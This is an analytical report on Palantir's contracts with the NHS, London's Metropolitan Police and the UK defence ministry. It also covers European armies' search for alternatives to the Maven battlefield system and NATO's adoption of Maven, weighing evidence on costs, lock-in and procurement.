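According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, Palantir may process the data only on NHS instructions and may not use them to train AI models. The data stay in British data centres, and Palantir staff outside the UK may not access personal data. Because Palantir supplies the platform as a cloud service, these terms do not settle whether US authorities could obtain the data under the CLOUD Act.

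### Whether the platform has helped

Zubir Ahmed, then a junior health minister, said in April 2026 that the programme had exceeded every target since it began in March 2024 (UK Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). In June the government credited it with helping more than 100,000 additional patients undergo procedures, in an answer published by UK Parliament (2026).

Claims about extra operations come from comparing hospitals before and after they install the platform. If a hospital performs 1,000 operations in the six months before and 1,050 in the six months after, this method attributes the extra 50 to the platform, even if the hospital also hired two surgeons. In a note since added to its website and quoted by Foxglove, NHS England says that it cannot draw conclusions about cause and effect from such figures. In July the Office for Statistics Regulation said that NHS England did not have enough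 evidence that the platform had directly caused improvements, according to The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*.

Comparing hospitals that have a tool with hospitals that do not is more informative than comparing hospitals before and after they adopt it. NHS England had credited its discharge tool with a 15% fall in delayed discharges, but the Health Foundation, a think tank, reported no noticeable improvement at hospitals with the tool compared with those without it. Foxglove found that nearly a third of trusts with the scheduling tool performed fewer operations afterwards. This is weaker evidence because it is another before-and-after comparison, and those trusts may have lost staff or closed an operating theatre.

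Many hospitals hardly use the software. NHS England counted 139 trusts as "live" in June, but 54 of them had not logged in to a set of apps Palantir built for problems such as waiting lists and cancer diagnosis. Democracy for Sale obtained these figures through a freedom of information request and reported them in *Ditch Palantir's £330m NHS contract, MPs and campaigners tell Burnham*. Of the other 85 trusts, 46 used just one of the eight apps for which NHS England released data. The figures do not cover everything a trust can do on the platform, so some of the 54 may use it for other work.

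The government's infrastructure authority now expects the programme to cost £1.1 billion over its lifetime and bring £808 million in benefits, according to TechRadar's *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS’s fragmented governance problem?*. Palantir's Louis Mosley gave a much better ratio in The London Economic's *Ministers look to scrap Palantir's £330m NHS contract*, putting the benefits at £150 million by the end of the decade, or £5 for every pound spent. That ratio implies only £30 million of spending, less than a tenth of the contract's value, so it cannot describe the whole programme.

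The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, plans to report on the platform's costs and rollout this winter. Imperial College London is evaluating the platform's effects for NHS England, but its final report is due in 2029, too late to help the NHS write the requirements for a new platform.

### The break clause of February 2027

Politicians use the term "break clause" for the end of the contract's first term. NHS England committed to only three years, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more, to March 2031 at the latest. Contracts Finder's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2025), the government's public notice, gives 15 February 2027, apparently as the end of the first term. NHS England says March 2027, three years after the contract formally began.

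Two parliamentary committees wanted the government to leave at the February 2027 break clause. *Rewiring the state*, published by one of them, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, on 3 June 2026, called Palantir's growing presence in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness". The committee wanted ministers to either build a replacement in-house or find a British-owned supplier, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. It also asked for a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, and for the government's plans to protect citizens' data if US authorities used the CLOUD Act. Mosley called the recommendation to use the break clause "irresponsible".

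The Health and Social Care Committee followed on 9 July with a letter telling the health ministry to prepare a replacement for March 2027. SoylentNews (2026), reposting an article from The Register, reports that the MPs pointed to the government's admission that some trusts already had better tools than the platform offered. They also feared that patients who distrust Palantir would refuse to share their data. Savage Minds' *The NHS and Palantir* reports that the health campaign group Medact counted more than 81,000 patients who had complained to their local hospitals about the software.

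The committees cannot bind the government. *Minister insists ownership of patient data not being transferred to Palantir* (McDonald, 2026) reports that Preet Kaur Gill, then minister for health innovation, said in June that the NHS could not base its purchases on political preference. The decision passed to Andy Burnham's new government. While Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester, the region's health service preferred its own data platform to Palantir's.

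On 16 November Burnham's health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would extend the contract by two years and end it in 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that formal procurement of a new platform will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. The tender will favour open standards and give British technology more opportunity, but foreign firms can bid. Frith did not say whether Palantir would be one of them.

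Good Law Project celebrated the end date in *WIN* (2026) and said the transition will begin in January. Palantir called the extension good news for patients and promised to invest more in Britain.

### Could the NHS have left earlier?

Ministers concluded that removing Palantir in early 2027 would be too disruptive. The Financial Times reported in November that their review had found it impractical to replace the company within four months. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) replies for Foxglove that nobody had to replace it that quickly. Palantir must provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends, to keep the service running while a successor takes over.

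This answers the four-month argument well. Support for 24 months from March 2027 would have lasted until March 2029, when the extended contract now ends. An 18-month procurement starting in early 2027 would have finished in the autumn of 2028 and left about half a year for the move, which is short but more than the government's own timetable allows.

If the new procurement starts on 1 July 2027 and takes 18 months, it will finish at the end of December 2028, three months before the contract ends; an October start would mean finishing after the contract ends. The platform was live at 139 trusts and 35 regional boards in May 2026, and a new supplier could hardly move them all in three months. The NHS will therefore probably need Palantir's help beyond March 2029, through the 24 months of support or one of the remaining one-year options.

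An extension is also better for Palantir than a termination with support, because the company can keep adding users and tools for two more years instead of having to help its successor. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) reports that on the morning of Frith's statement, Palantir's chief lobbyist emailed MPs to say how the company would use the time to position itself for future contracts.

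### What a replacement would need

Any move away from Palantir involves mapping and rebuilding, which a new NHS supplier would have to do for every trust and board, but it would have some existing work to build on. NHS England says it owns the shared data model (its version of the ontology) and the tools its staff have built. It also says it can export the data at any time, that the contract sets terms for moving to another supplier, and that NHS staff already maintain many of the national tools.

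Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat member of the science committee, told parliament that the NHS is paying for a subscription and will have no software left when it ends, according to TechRadar's *Government considers break clause in Palantir’s £330 million NHS data contract*. He and NHS England disagree about who owns specially written software, but both may be partly right in practice. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, and a tool written to run inside Foundry will probably not work without it, even if the NHS owns the design.

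Ministers have not named a company that could take over the whole platform. The best-known alternative is Greater Manchester's system, which the local NHS considers "years ahead" of Palantir's tools, according to Dark. Medact wants the NHS to build on local systems like this one and decide region by region what each hospital needs. Hospitals with good software would then not have to replace it needlessly. But a system that works in one region is still unproven for all of England, and other regions may lack the staff to run it.

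The housing ministry has already replaced Palantir on a small scale. In 2022 the company provided a free system for Homes for Ukraine, a scheme to house refugees, and within two years the price had risen to more than £10 million. The ministry moved the work in-house and says it has saved millions of pounds. Replacing the software for one scheme was much simpler than replacing it for well over a hundred hospital trusts would be.

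Nobody has published an estimate of what it would cost to replace the NHS platform, and the costed exit plan that MPs requested had not appeared by early December. The public debate therefore has no figure to compare with the known price of staying. Leaving would mean paying a new supplier and, for a period, running both platforms at once. The new supplier would also have to work with the hospitals' old computer systems. Three quarters of NHS providers have identified investments they need to make in outdated technology, whoever runs the platform.

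### The Metropolitan Police contract

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, first used Palantir's software to investigate its own staff. A pilot combined records the force already held about its officers, including data from work phones. According to a letter from the force's deputy commissioner, *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement* (Jukes, 2026), the pilot revealed undeclared relationships, fraud and sexual misconduct. It began as a three-month trial, and the force extended it for another three months. Dark puts the price at less than £500,000, the limit above which the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) has to approve the force's spending.

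The police then wanted a much larger system to automate intelligence work in criminal investigations. The contract was worth £25.3 million in the first year and £24.8 million in an optional second year, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Palantir moves to sue Mayor of London over blocked Met AI contract*. Jukes gives the example of searching for about 50 people across 50 intelligence reports, which takes ten employees around eight hours. He expected one person to do it in an hour with the software. He forecast savings of £75.5 million over two years. The force planned to cut 1,150 posts and use the software to make up for 500 of them.

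On 21 May 2026, MOPAC refused to approve the contract. Kaya Comer-Schwartz, Mayor Sadiq Khan's deputy for policing, accused the police of a "clear and serious breach" of procedure because they had not obtained MOPAC's approval for their procurement strategy, the plan for how to find a supplier. According to Novara Media's *Sadiq Khan Blocks £50m Palantir AI Deal With Met Police*, she objected that they had seriously engaged only with Palantir. She also said they had not shown that the contract was good value. If the police choose a supplier before asking for approval, MOPAC can only accept that supplier or leave the police without the software.

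Jukes denied any breach of the law and said the dispute was about the two bodies' internal rules. The police's executive committee had endorsed the plan on 31 March, and a MOPAC representative at the meeting did not object to seeking approval in parallel. The police sent MOPAC their papers on 2 April. They used a framework, a list of suppliers that central government has already vetted, and a desk-based comparison found only one supplier that met their requirements.

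But his own timeline supports MOPAC on the main point. By 10 April the police had run the selection and conditionally approved a contract with the one supplier they had found, though MOPAC was not due to consider the plan until 13 April. The finding that only Palantir qualified also depends on how the police wrote the requirements, which makes it less conclusive. Jukes himself attributed the result to how specialised the requirements were.

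### Palantir's lawsuit and the October settlement

Khan's office had weakened its position in April, before the refusal, when his spokesperson said that Londoners wanted public money to go only to companies that share the city's values. Palantir sued MOPAC at the High Court in June, arguing that MOPAC had imposed an "unlawful veto" by considering the company's values and ethics, according to Jewish News' *Sadiq Khan’s emails to be searched in Palantir legal battle*. MOPAC replied that it had refused because of the missing approval and the lack of competition.

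In June it emerged that Khan had nevertheless allowed a smaller purchase, a £2 million, 12-month contract between Palantir and the police (Sheera, 2026, *Sadiq Khan Backtracks on Blocking Palantir From Met Contract*). The money was probably for the misconduct system, which the police had asked to keep for another 12 months. The approval makes it harder to argue that Khan was boycotting the company.

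The court set a trial for January 2027, and the two sides began arguing over documents. Palantir said MOPAC's request for its internal records could force it to review about 150,000 of them, according to Eastern Eye.

Palantir and MOPAC settled the lawsuit on 14 October. CNA's *Palantir and London mayor's office settle lawsuit over UK police contract* reports that both withdrew their allegations in a joint statement. MOPAC said that its decision "was not based on Palantir's values or ethics" and that it had never had a policy of refusing to contract with the company. It also acknowledged that reports of the spokesperson's remark could have given the wrong impression.

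Each side pays its own legal costs, and neither admitted liability or paid damages, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Palantir and Sadiq Khan drop legal battle over Met contract*. The Jewish Chronicle's *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’* puts the cost to taxpayers at up to £3.3 million, more than the price of the contract Khan approved in June.

Palantir got the statement it wanted but not the £50 million contract. The police have started a new procurement, in which MOPAC must treat Palantir like any other bidder but does not have to approve its appointment. The company had feared that other public authorities would also reject it because of its leaders' views, and it can now cite the statement if any do. But the settlement sets no legal precedent, because the court never ruled on whether a public body may take such views into account.

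### The Ministry of Defence

The Ministry of Defence has bought from Palantir since at least 2015 and signed a three-year agreement with it in 2022. On 18 September 2025 the defence secretary, John Healey, signed a wider partnership. The UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* says that Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, create up to 350 jobs and make London its European base for defence. The two sides would look for military projects worth up to £750 million over five years.

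The defence ministry placed its main order on 30 December 2025, for £240.6 million, in the same month that MPs cited the Swiss army's findings against Palantir. The agreement runs until March 2029 and is worth more than three times the previous one, according to europeanpowell. The ministry avoided a tender by relying on an exemption for cases where technical reasons rule out competition. The Spanish defence ministry used much the same argument for Gotham.

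British forces use the software to combine data for planning and decisions. Under the partnership, Palantir is also supposed to help develop targeting systems. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, defended the contracts in parliament in February 2026. In Hansard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), he attributes the 2022 agreement to the growing importance of fast decisions and the technology's effect on operations, including in Ukraine.

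He explained why the ministry wants such software, but not why it invited no other bids. A member of the House of Lords said the next day that British companies were understood to be interested in the contract. The member also asked about a meeting that the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, had with Palantir in Washington in February 2025, according to Hansard. Peter Mandelson, then ambassador, attended the meeting and held shares in a firm that worked for Palantir. These facts raise a fair question about access, but they are not evidence that the meeting led to the contract. The science committee later asked the government to give its reasons for the direct award.

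Lock-in may be one reason the defence ministry gave Palantir a contract without competition. Britain's electricity grid operator did the same, reportedly because its critical processes relied too heavily on the company's software. The ministry has not said that it depends on Palantir this heavily. But if it does not test other products before March 2029, it will find it even easier to argue then that only Palantir can do the work.

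## Armies that want their own software: Germany, France, the Netherlands and Denmark

Britain's defence ministry is staying with Palantir, but four other European countries want battlefield software that does not depend on an American company. None of the four has a full substitute for Maven in service. Germany has kept Palantir away from its military databases and is choosing between other products. France is building a system called Arcadia. The Netherlands wants to replace the Palantir software its forces already use, and Denmark reportedly broke off talks about buying Maven.

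### What battlefield software has to do

Police and intelligence analysts mostly search existing records, and if the network fails for an hour, the case can usually wait. An army in combat works with data that goes out of date while staff are looking at it. A vehicle driving at 30 km/h covers 500 metres in a minute, so a three-minute-old position may be wrong by 1.5 kilometres.

The software therefore has to take in drone video, radar tracks, satellite images, intercepted radio signals and soldiers' reports as they arrive. It must then put them on one map with the right time and place, and work out whether a radar track and a shape in a video are the same vehicle. This is like merging the two Berger records in the earlier example, except that a vehicle keeps moving and there is no date of birth to match on.

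An image model then marks objects that look like tanks, guns or launchers. Suppose a day's pictures of a region contain 20 tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles. A model that finds 18 of the tanks and mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for tanks will mark 118 objects, 100 of which will be civilian. Staff have to compare each marked object with other sources before an officer approves it as a target. The officer's approval does little to catch the model's mistakes if it takes five seconds and rests only on the model's label.

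Once the officer approves a target, the software sends the coordinates to a gun battery or drone crew in a format their equipment accepts. It also needs the current positions of friendly troops.

All this has to work on poor connections, because an enemy will jam radio links and attack command posts. A brigade that loses contact with headquarters needs its own copy of the map and the image models. When the link returns, the software has to reconcile the two copies. If headquarters cancelled a target while the link was down because refugees arrived there, the cancellation has to reach the brigade before anybody fires.

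Armies also have to exchange data with allies while withholding what they do not want to share. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the German army, raised this issue at a conference in Berlin in November, saying "we always fight in alliances". CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*, a Reuters report of 16 November 2026, lists this issue among the problems armed forces have yet to settle, along with data security and who trains the AI.

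### Germany refuses to let company staff near its data

Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German military's cyber command, told the newspaper Handelsblatt in April 2026 that he did not see a contract with Palantir happening "at all at the moment". The military was looking for software for a private cloud that would join its databases, detect possible targets and suggest what to do about them.

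Daum acknowledged that German forces use NATO's version of Maven and see the insights it produces. But he said that Palantir employees operate it at NATO, and that giving industry staff access to Germany's national database was inconceivable for now, according to Reuters' *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Bundeswehr setzt nicht auf Palantir-Software* reports that he also said Palantir failed to meet certain German military requirements.

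Palantir replied that it can install its systems without an internet connection. It also warned that Germany would find it harder to operate with its allies if it stayed outside Maven. The military rejected this and said the software it chose would connect fully to NATO's systems, according to *Alman ordusundan ABD'li Palantir'e "veri güvenliği" engeli*, a Turkish account of the dispute.

An isolated installation does not keep out the technicians Daum was worried about. Louis Mosley's claim that customers can run Maven without Palantir would better address his concern, if it is true of an installation as large as Germany's. Daum's objection also applies to every other supplier, because employees of a French or German software company are industry staff too. The military therefore needs a product that soldiers can run and repair themselves, and enough soldiers who know how.

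About 20 companies had applied by April, and the military had picked three to test over the summer. They were ChapsVision; Almato, a Stuttgart subsidiary of the IT group Datagroup; and Orcrist, a Berlin start-up. The military planned to award a contract by the end of the year.

In September, according to Prothom Alo's *German military evaluating 30 AI tool for introduction from 2027*, Daum said the military was now evaluating a much larger field of 30 tools, most of them German. He was optimistic about having a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028. *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026) calls the evaluation a market survey, which public buyers often carry out before a tender to find out what products exist.

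The three candidates reported in April and the 30 reported in September may belong to different purchases, one for the cloud and one for the battlefield. Or the military may have widened its search after the summer tests, in which case the contract planned for the end of 2026 has probably been delayed.

By mid-November the military had shortlisted a handful of products, none of them Palantir's, CNA reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The person said the candidates would not match Palantir's capabilities but would be good enough, would keep national data under German control, and should achieve about 80% of what is needed within a year.

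Several outlets have repeated the 80% figure, but it is one person's forecast, not a test result. It is a share of what the military needs, not of what Palantir's software can do, and the military has not published a list of its needs. The figure also does not show which functions would be missing. A brigade could manage for a year without automatic ammunition orders, but not without a working link to its artillery.

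German officers are also wary of Palantir's role in training AI models. Palantir and Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, have set up a data room with battlefield material. The German military's cyber centre warned manufacturers and federal intelligence services about it because Berlin fears losing control over AI models, according to Intelligence Online's *Warsaw steps up talks with European firms to free itself from Palantir* (2026). German companies that heed the warning would go without useful training data, because image models learn from labelled examples and few places produce as many pictures of modern tanks under trees, in smoke or half destroyed as Ukraine does.

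Daum refused only for the time being, and Mosley told Reuters that he still hopes to persuade Germany. He argues that Palantir's software has been used in a war and works today, an argument that will get stronger if the prototype is late.

### France: from Artemis to Arcadia

France started earlier, when its defence procurement agency launched Artemis, a system for analysing very large amounts of military data, in 2017. Athea, the joint venture that also competed for the domestic intelligence service's contract, worked on it. The armed forces have used a version called Artemis IA since 2023, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense : Arcadia, l'écosystème numérique que la France veut faire émerger* (2026). During those six years, other armies had seen what Maven could do.

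Patrick Moreau, one of the architects of Artemis at Thales, says that Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg, Romania, the Netherlands and Canada have shown an interest in it, but he did not mention any orders. ERR reports that he contrasted Artemis with Palantir's "black box".

Arcadia builds on Artemis and is meant to meet more of commanders' needs in the field. General Patrick Justel, the French army's deputy chief of staff, called it "our answer to Maven" in June 2026. The army developed it with Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus, and had already tried it in two large exercises, Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France. *Franța va testa cu NATO alternativa la Maven Smart, Arcadia* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that the army was about to take Arcadia to a NATO exercise in Poland that checks whether allied systems can work together.

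These exercises are better evidence than a sales presentation because soldiers used the software alongside other units and equipment. But the conditions were still very different from war, where an enemy can choose when to disrupt the network.

#### Servers at each command post

The main technical difference Justel claims between Arcadia and Maven is that Arcadia is "extremely decentralised". Command posts rely on a mesh of servers in the field instead of one distant cloud, and each server can pass data on through several others. If the enemy destroys a post or cuts its connection, the others can carry on, according to Mediafax's *Exerciții NATO*. Justel added that such a network is easier to deploy.

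The design works well where connections are poor, but soldiers have to guard, power and update many small server rooms, some of them in vehicles. A captured server may hold secret data. The posts also have to reconcile their copies of the map every time they reconnect.

Palantir may not be as far behind on this as Justel suggests. In February 2026 the US defence department's IT agency cleared the company to run its software, including for secret data, on local hardware in the field. According to *Palantir-Aktie dennoch im Minus*, an article for investors, US forces can now use it at mobile command posts without a permanent connection. The clearance is for the US military, so it does not show how well NATO's version would work in the same conditions.

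The French military relies partly on Mistral AI, a Paris company, for its language models. The armed forces ministry gave Mistral a framework agreement in January 2026. The company's models are to run on French infrastructure, and it will adapt them with defence data, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The army has also developed its own language model for staff officers, named Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff. It summarises information, extracts operational data and helps officers draft possible plans, but commanders still make the decisions.

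#### The dispute over NATO's standards

Justel also claimed that Arcadia, unlike Maven, follows NATO's federated mission networking standards, which set out how national networks connect in a joint operation. Palantir replied that Maven complies with the principles of these standards and has been shown to meet two NATO data security standards that underpin them. The company said it was working with NATO on formal certification.

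Colonel Arnel David of NATO's Maven task force said his team had connected it to more than ten other NATO systems and was focusing on final certification. A spokesman for NATO's military headquarters said Maven allows allied systems to work together and nations are free to choose their own systems.

In June 2026 Maven was exchanging data with other systems but did not yet have the full certificate. Justel had a point about the certification, although commanders will care more about whether the data arrive. Palantir said it would welcome connecting to Arcadia. That matters more to France than who wins the argument, because French units under NATO command will have to exchange data with Maven anyway.

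#### Contracts, dates and money

Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the procurement agency, told Reuters in November that the agency planned to award at least some Arcadia contracts by the end of 2026. It wants a version that units can use in the field by mid-2027. But after the forces presented Arcadia to the press on 29 September, *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026) reported that it would not enter service before the end of 2027. Boursorama also expects the rollout to begin at that time.

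Both dates can be right if a few units get a first version in the summer and the rest follow from the winter. A contract signed in late December would leave the suppliers about six months to produce that first version. That is feasible only because they can start from the software the army has already used in exercises.

The agency wants several suppliers, so it will have to find out for itself which one is at fault when a target appears on one supplier's map but not on another's. According to La Lettre's *Thales : Patrice Caine joue son va-tout* (2026), the programme will be worth billions of euros and Thales will probably face strong competition from ChapsVision and the Danish company Systematic.

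France failed to get EU money for the programme. According to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026), the project was too French for Brussels for now, although the shortlisted bidders included about ten manufacturers from several countries. The failure is awkward because Justel wants to offer the system to other European armies. He says those armies tell him that they chose Maven because there was no other option and would take a European product if one existed.

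In July 2026 France and Germany signed a joint declaration after talks between President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz. They agreed to examine "a European sovereign digital backbone" for data security, AI and cloud services, starting from Arcadia and unnamed comparable German products, according to The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. The agreement did not include an order for software, and Germany has since continued its own search.

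### The Netherlands wants an alternative by 2028

The Dutch forces have a harder task than the German ones because they already use Palantir software. Derk Boswijk, the minister responsible for buying arms, told Reuters in November that the Netherlands wants a European alternative within two years. His ministry is meeting possible suppliers and will probably need a combination of Dutch and other European companies. He said Europe has a lot of knowledge about AI and decision-making, but that it is "very fragmented".

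The aim is somewhat older than that interview. natoaktual.cz, a Czech news site, mentioned a two-year goal in June. Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026) reports that the Dutch army announced in late October that it wanted an alternative by 2028. Two years from June is mid-2028 and two years from November is late 2028, so the target may already have moved by a few months.

The Dutch government has not said which Palantir product its forces use or what they use it for, and it withheld its spending figures from the journalists who surveyed European contracts. This makes it hard to estimate how long a replacement would take. A tool used by a few dozen intelligence analysts could be replaced in a year, but one that supplies data to every headquarters would take much longer, even with a good product available.

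If the Dutch choose a combination of suppliers, they will have to pay somebody to join the parts. They could save some of that work by waiting for Arcadia or the German product and adapting it. But Arcadia's general rollout may not begin until the end of 2027, and Germany expects its own system to be in full use in 2028, so the Dutch would be adopting software that had been used very little.

### Denmark and the unexplained signature

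Denmark has the clearest political reason of the four to avoid an American supplier, because Trump repeatedly threatened to take control of Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom. Yet the Danish military was negotiating with Palantir at the height of that crisis.

The defence minister had set out the government's approach before a parliamentary committee in September 2025. Forsvarsministeriet's *Talepapir til samråd M om sikkerhedsrisici relateret til firmaet Palantir* (2025), the minister's speaking notes, states that the military applies the same strict security requirements to every supplier, whatever its nationality, owners or political connections, and would not choose a product uncritically because allies or Ukraine use it. But the minister acknowledged that a number of areas lacked enough competitive alternatives to American products.

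*Midt i Grønland-kaoset forhandlet det danske forsvaret med Palantir* (Egeris, 2026) draws on earlier reporting by the Danish engineering newspaper Ingeniøren. It reports that Palantir's Danish staff then held meetings at the highest level with the military and corresponded closely with its buyers. The military was considering an AI system that, like Maven, would combine data from different kinds of forces, give a detailed picture of the battlefield and help to select targets.

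The Danish news site Altinget later reported that the military had been told to stop its talks about Maven. This account comes second-hand from VietNamNet's *Ba Lan đặt cược vào công nghệ AI chiến trường của Mỹ*, which gives no reason or date. The threats over Greenland are the likely reason, since Intelligence Online wrote in August that they were pushing Copenhagen to look for a replacement for Palantir.

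#### What Denmark signed

Reports about what Denmark bought seem to contradict each other. The correspondence that Ingeniøren uncovered mentions an unexplained signature. The Swedish newspaper Dagens ETC published chat messages in which Palantir's former sales agent in Denmark discussed a sale of Maven. Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir* lists the Danish defence authorities among Palantir's existing users.

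The sale in the chat messages was to Sweden. Palantir sold Maven there in the autumn of 2025, according to the Swedish report summarised in Omni's *Uppgifter*. Palantir's head in Sweden has confirmed working with the Swedish military, but neither side has confirmed that the product is Maven.

According to the list of users, which includes customers of any Palantir software, not all of them have Maven. The Danish user may be an intelligence service. Intelligence Online had reported by June that Danish intelligence depended on Palantir and was discreetly looking for a way to end that dependence. Denmark's foreign intelligence service belongs to the defence ministry, so it would count as a defence authority.

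The signature could be on a confidentiality agreement, a trial agreement or something larger. A signed contract for Maven is unlikely, because the military was told to stop negotiating, which would hardly have been necessary if it had already bought the software. The evidence suggests that the Danish military negotiated over Maven but did not buy it, and that an intelligence service may use another Palantir product.

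#### The police keep Palantir

Danish police, the country's best-documented Palantir customer, expanded their use of its software during the dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper Børsen revealed that the national police had hired Palantir to supply software to Greenland's police as well (Panduro 2026, *Amerikansk selskab har fået adgang til Grønlands Politi*). Greenland was an odd place to add an American supplier in 2026. Critics feared that Thiel or US intelligence could gain access to sensitive information, though they did not report a leak.

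The military could stop talking at almost no cost, while the police would have to give up a system already in daily use.

The military's decision may not last. On 19 November the Danish parliament unanimously ratified a security agreement with the United States on Greenland, hoping to end the standoff (Jacobsen and Little, *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*, 2026). Six days later Denmark's right-of-centre parties, the "blue bloc", were calling for Palantir's return. The government prefers a Danish development project, which the bloc considers far too risky (Cedar News, *Forsvaret står i alvorligt dilemma*, 2026). If relations with Washington improve, the government will need stronger arguments about the quality of the Danish product.

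### The European products on offer

The products that these armies are looking at differ a great deal in how much experience lies behind them.

| Product | Main job | Known military use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SitaWare (Systematic, Denmark) | Shows commanders where units are and helps them give orders | German forces and parts of NATO |
| Artemis IA (Thales and Atos, France) | Analyses large amounts of military data | French forces, since 2023 |
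| Arcadia (several companies, France) | Combines data for commanders in the field | Exercises |
| Safran.AI's software (France) | Recognises objects in images | Partner in Arcadia |
| HexaForce (Thales, France) | Command software | No named customer |
| Clarity (Helsing, Germany) | Finds possible targets and prepares data for weapons | None |
| Comand AI's software (France) | Supports battlefield command | No named customer |

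Clarity, which Helsing presented on 11 November 2026, is the closest to Maven in its promised capabilities. According to the company, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) analyse satellite images, drone video and written reports. Infobae reports that the agents identify possible targets and prepare data for weapon systems, and that a person approves each target. Helsing's co-founder Gundbert Scherf says such a critical capability must be sovereign.

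The number of agents doesn't measure how often they are right. An army would need to know how many civilian vehicles Clarity wrongly marks for every real tank, and what it can still do when the connection fails. It should also ask how many targets an hour the software shows one officer, because human approval becomes a formality if there are too many.

Helsing told Reuters that it could supply a first version of its software within months to Germany's brigade in Lithuania, the German unit most likely to see combat in a war with Russia. The brigade would be a good place to test the software in peacetime, but its soldiers would need to keep their existing tools until they trusted the new software.

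SitaWare, by contrast, is already familiar to German soldiers, so the military would not have to train everybody from the beginning. Its established use is command, though, so an army that wanted to search thousands of drone videos for tanks would have to add other software.

Thales says that HexaForce is modular and draws on the company's more than two decades of operational experience with French forces and NATO. This does not mean that soldiers have used HexaForce itself for that long. Thales is discussing the product with several NATO members, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*.

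In June 2026, the Swedish arms manufacturer Saab agreed to buy 10% of Comand AI, a Paris start-up, for €11.1 million, which values the company at about €111 million. Armies expect decades of support for command software, and a company this size may fail or pass to a foreign owner in that time. Having Saab as a partner reduces the risk of failure.

An army could combine several of these products, for example Safran's image recognition with SitaWare's map and ChapsVision's search. Even if each worked well on its own, a target's cancellation would have to pass through three companies' software before it reached the gun crew. The army would have to test that path repeatedly, including with the radios switched off. Germany's prototype and the first field version of Arcadia, both due by the middle of 2027, should give soldiers a chance to run such tests.

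## NATO and Poland choose Palantir

NATO installed Palantir's Maven Smart System in its headquarters, and Poland bought a version for its armed forces, while Germany, France, the Netherlands and Denmark looked for battlefield software of their own. NATO wanted one system that could combine data from its 32 members. Poland's generals wanted a finished product soon, because the country lies on the alliance's eastern flank and would have little time to react to an attack.

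### A purchase in six months

NATO's communications agency, the NCIA, completed the purchase of Palantir's software on 25 March 2025, six months after the alliance set out what it needed. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) describes this as one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history. The software was for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. Neither side disclosed the price.

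The purchase was quick partly because the allies agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition (Rozouvan, 2025, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). A SHAPE representative said nine NATO countries already used Maven. NATO planned to show the software at an exercise that checks whether allied systems work together. For technical reasons, it did not plan to test Maven officially alongside other products there. If NATO compared Maven with a European product before the purchase, it has not published the results.

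NATO wanted to solve the old problem of incompatibility between its members' systems. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) gives the examples of secure radios that can't communicate with foreign models and fuel nozzles that don't fit foreign tanks. Maven had already joined separate databases within the US military. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

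### How the alliance uses Maven

NATO declared its version of Maven fully operational on 22 June 2026. According to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the NCIA confirmed that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, and NATO's security board cleared it for the classified network. Staff can therefore use it in real missions as well as exercises. NATO wrote the requirements itself, so meeting them does not show how Maven would perform in a war against Russia.

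The platform is partly a warning system. If units of Russia's 76th Air Assault Division gathered near the Estonian border, it would quickly flag them, according to Start Magazine's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia*. It can also look for weaknesses in NATO's defence plans. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence, which ended in May 2026, staff used it to automate parts of the script and the simulated enemy's responses. This saves work for exercise staff, but it is a different task from detecting real forces.

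AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025) reports that Maven lets 20 to 50 soldiers do battlefield data analysis that once took hundreds or even thousands. The comparison does not cover how often the smaller team makes mistakes.

More than 10,000 people now use NATO's version, according to AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. The eight-member task force in charge of it is led by two US Army officers and expects to double in size. Its director, Colonel Arnel David, plans to retire in early 2027.

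David says NATO has full sovereignty over the system because it owns the data, keeps them on its own servers and controls every software update. Fiona Bradley, a Palantir employee, told AFCEA that NATO staff operate the system, but Vice Admiral Daum of the German armed forces said in April that Palantir employees do. Bradley and Daum may be describing different work, since soldiers can run searches and build applications while Palantir's engineers maintain the underlying platform. Eight people could hardly maintain a system of this size alone, so they probably rely on the NCIA, Palantir or both.

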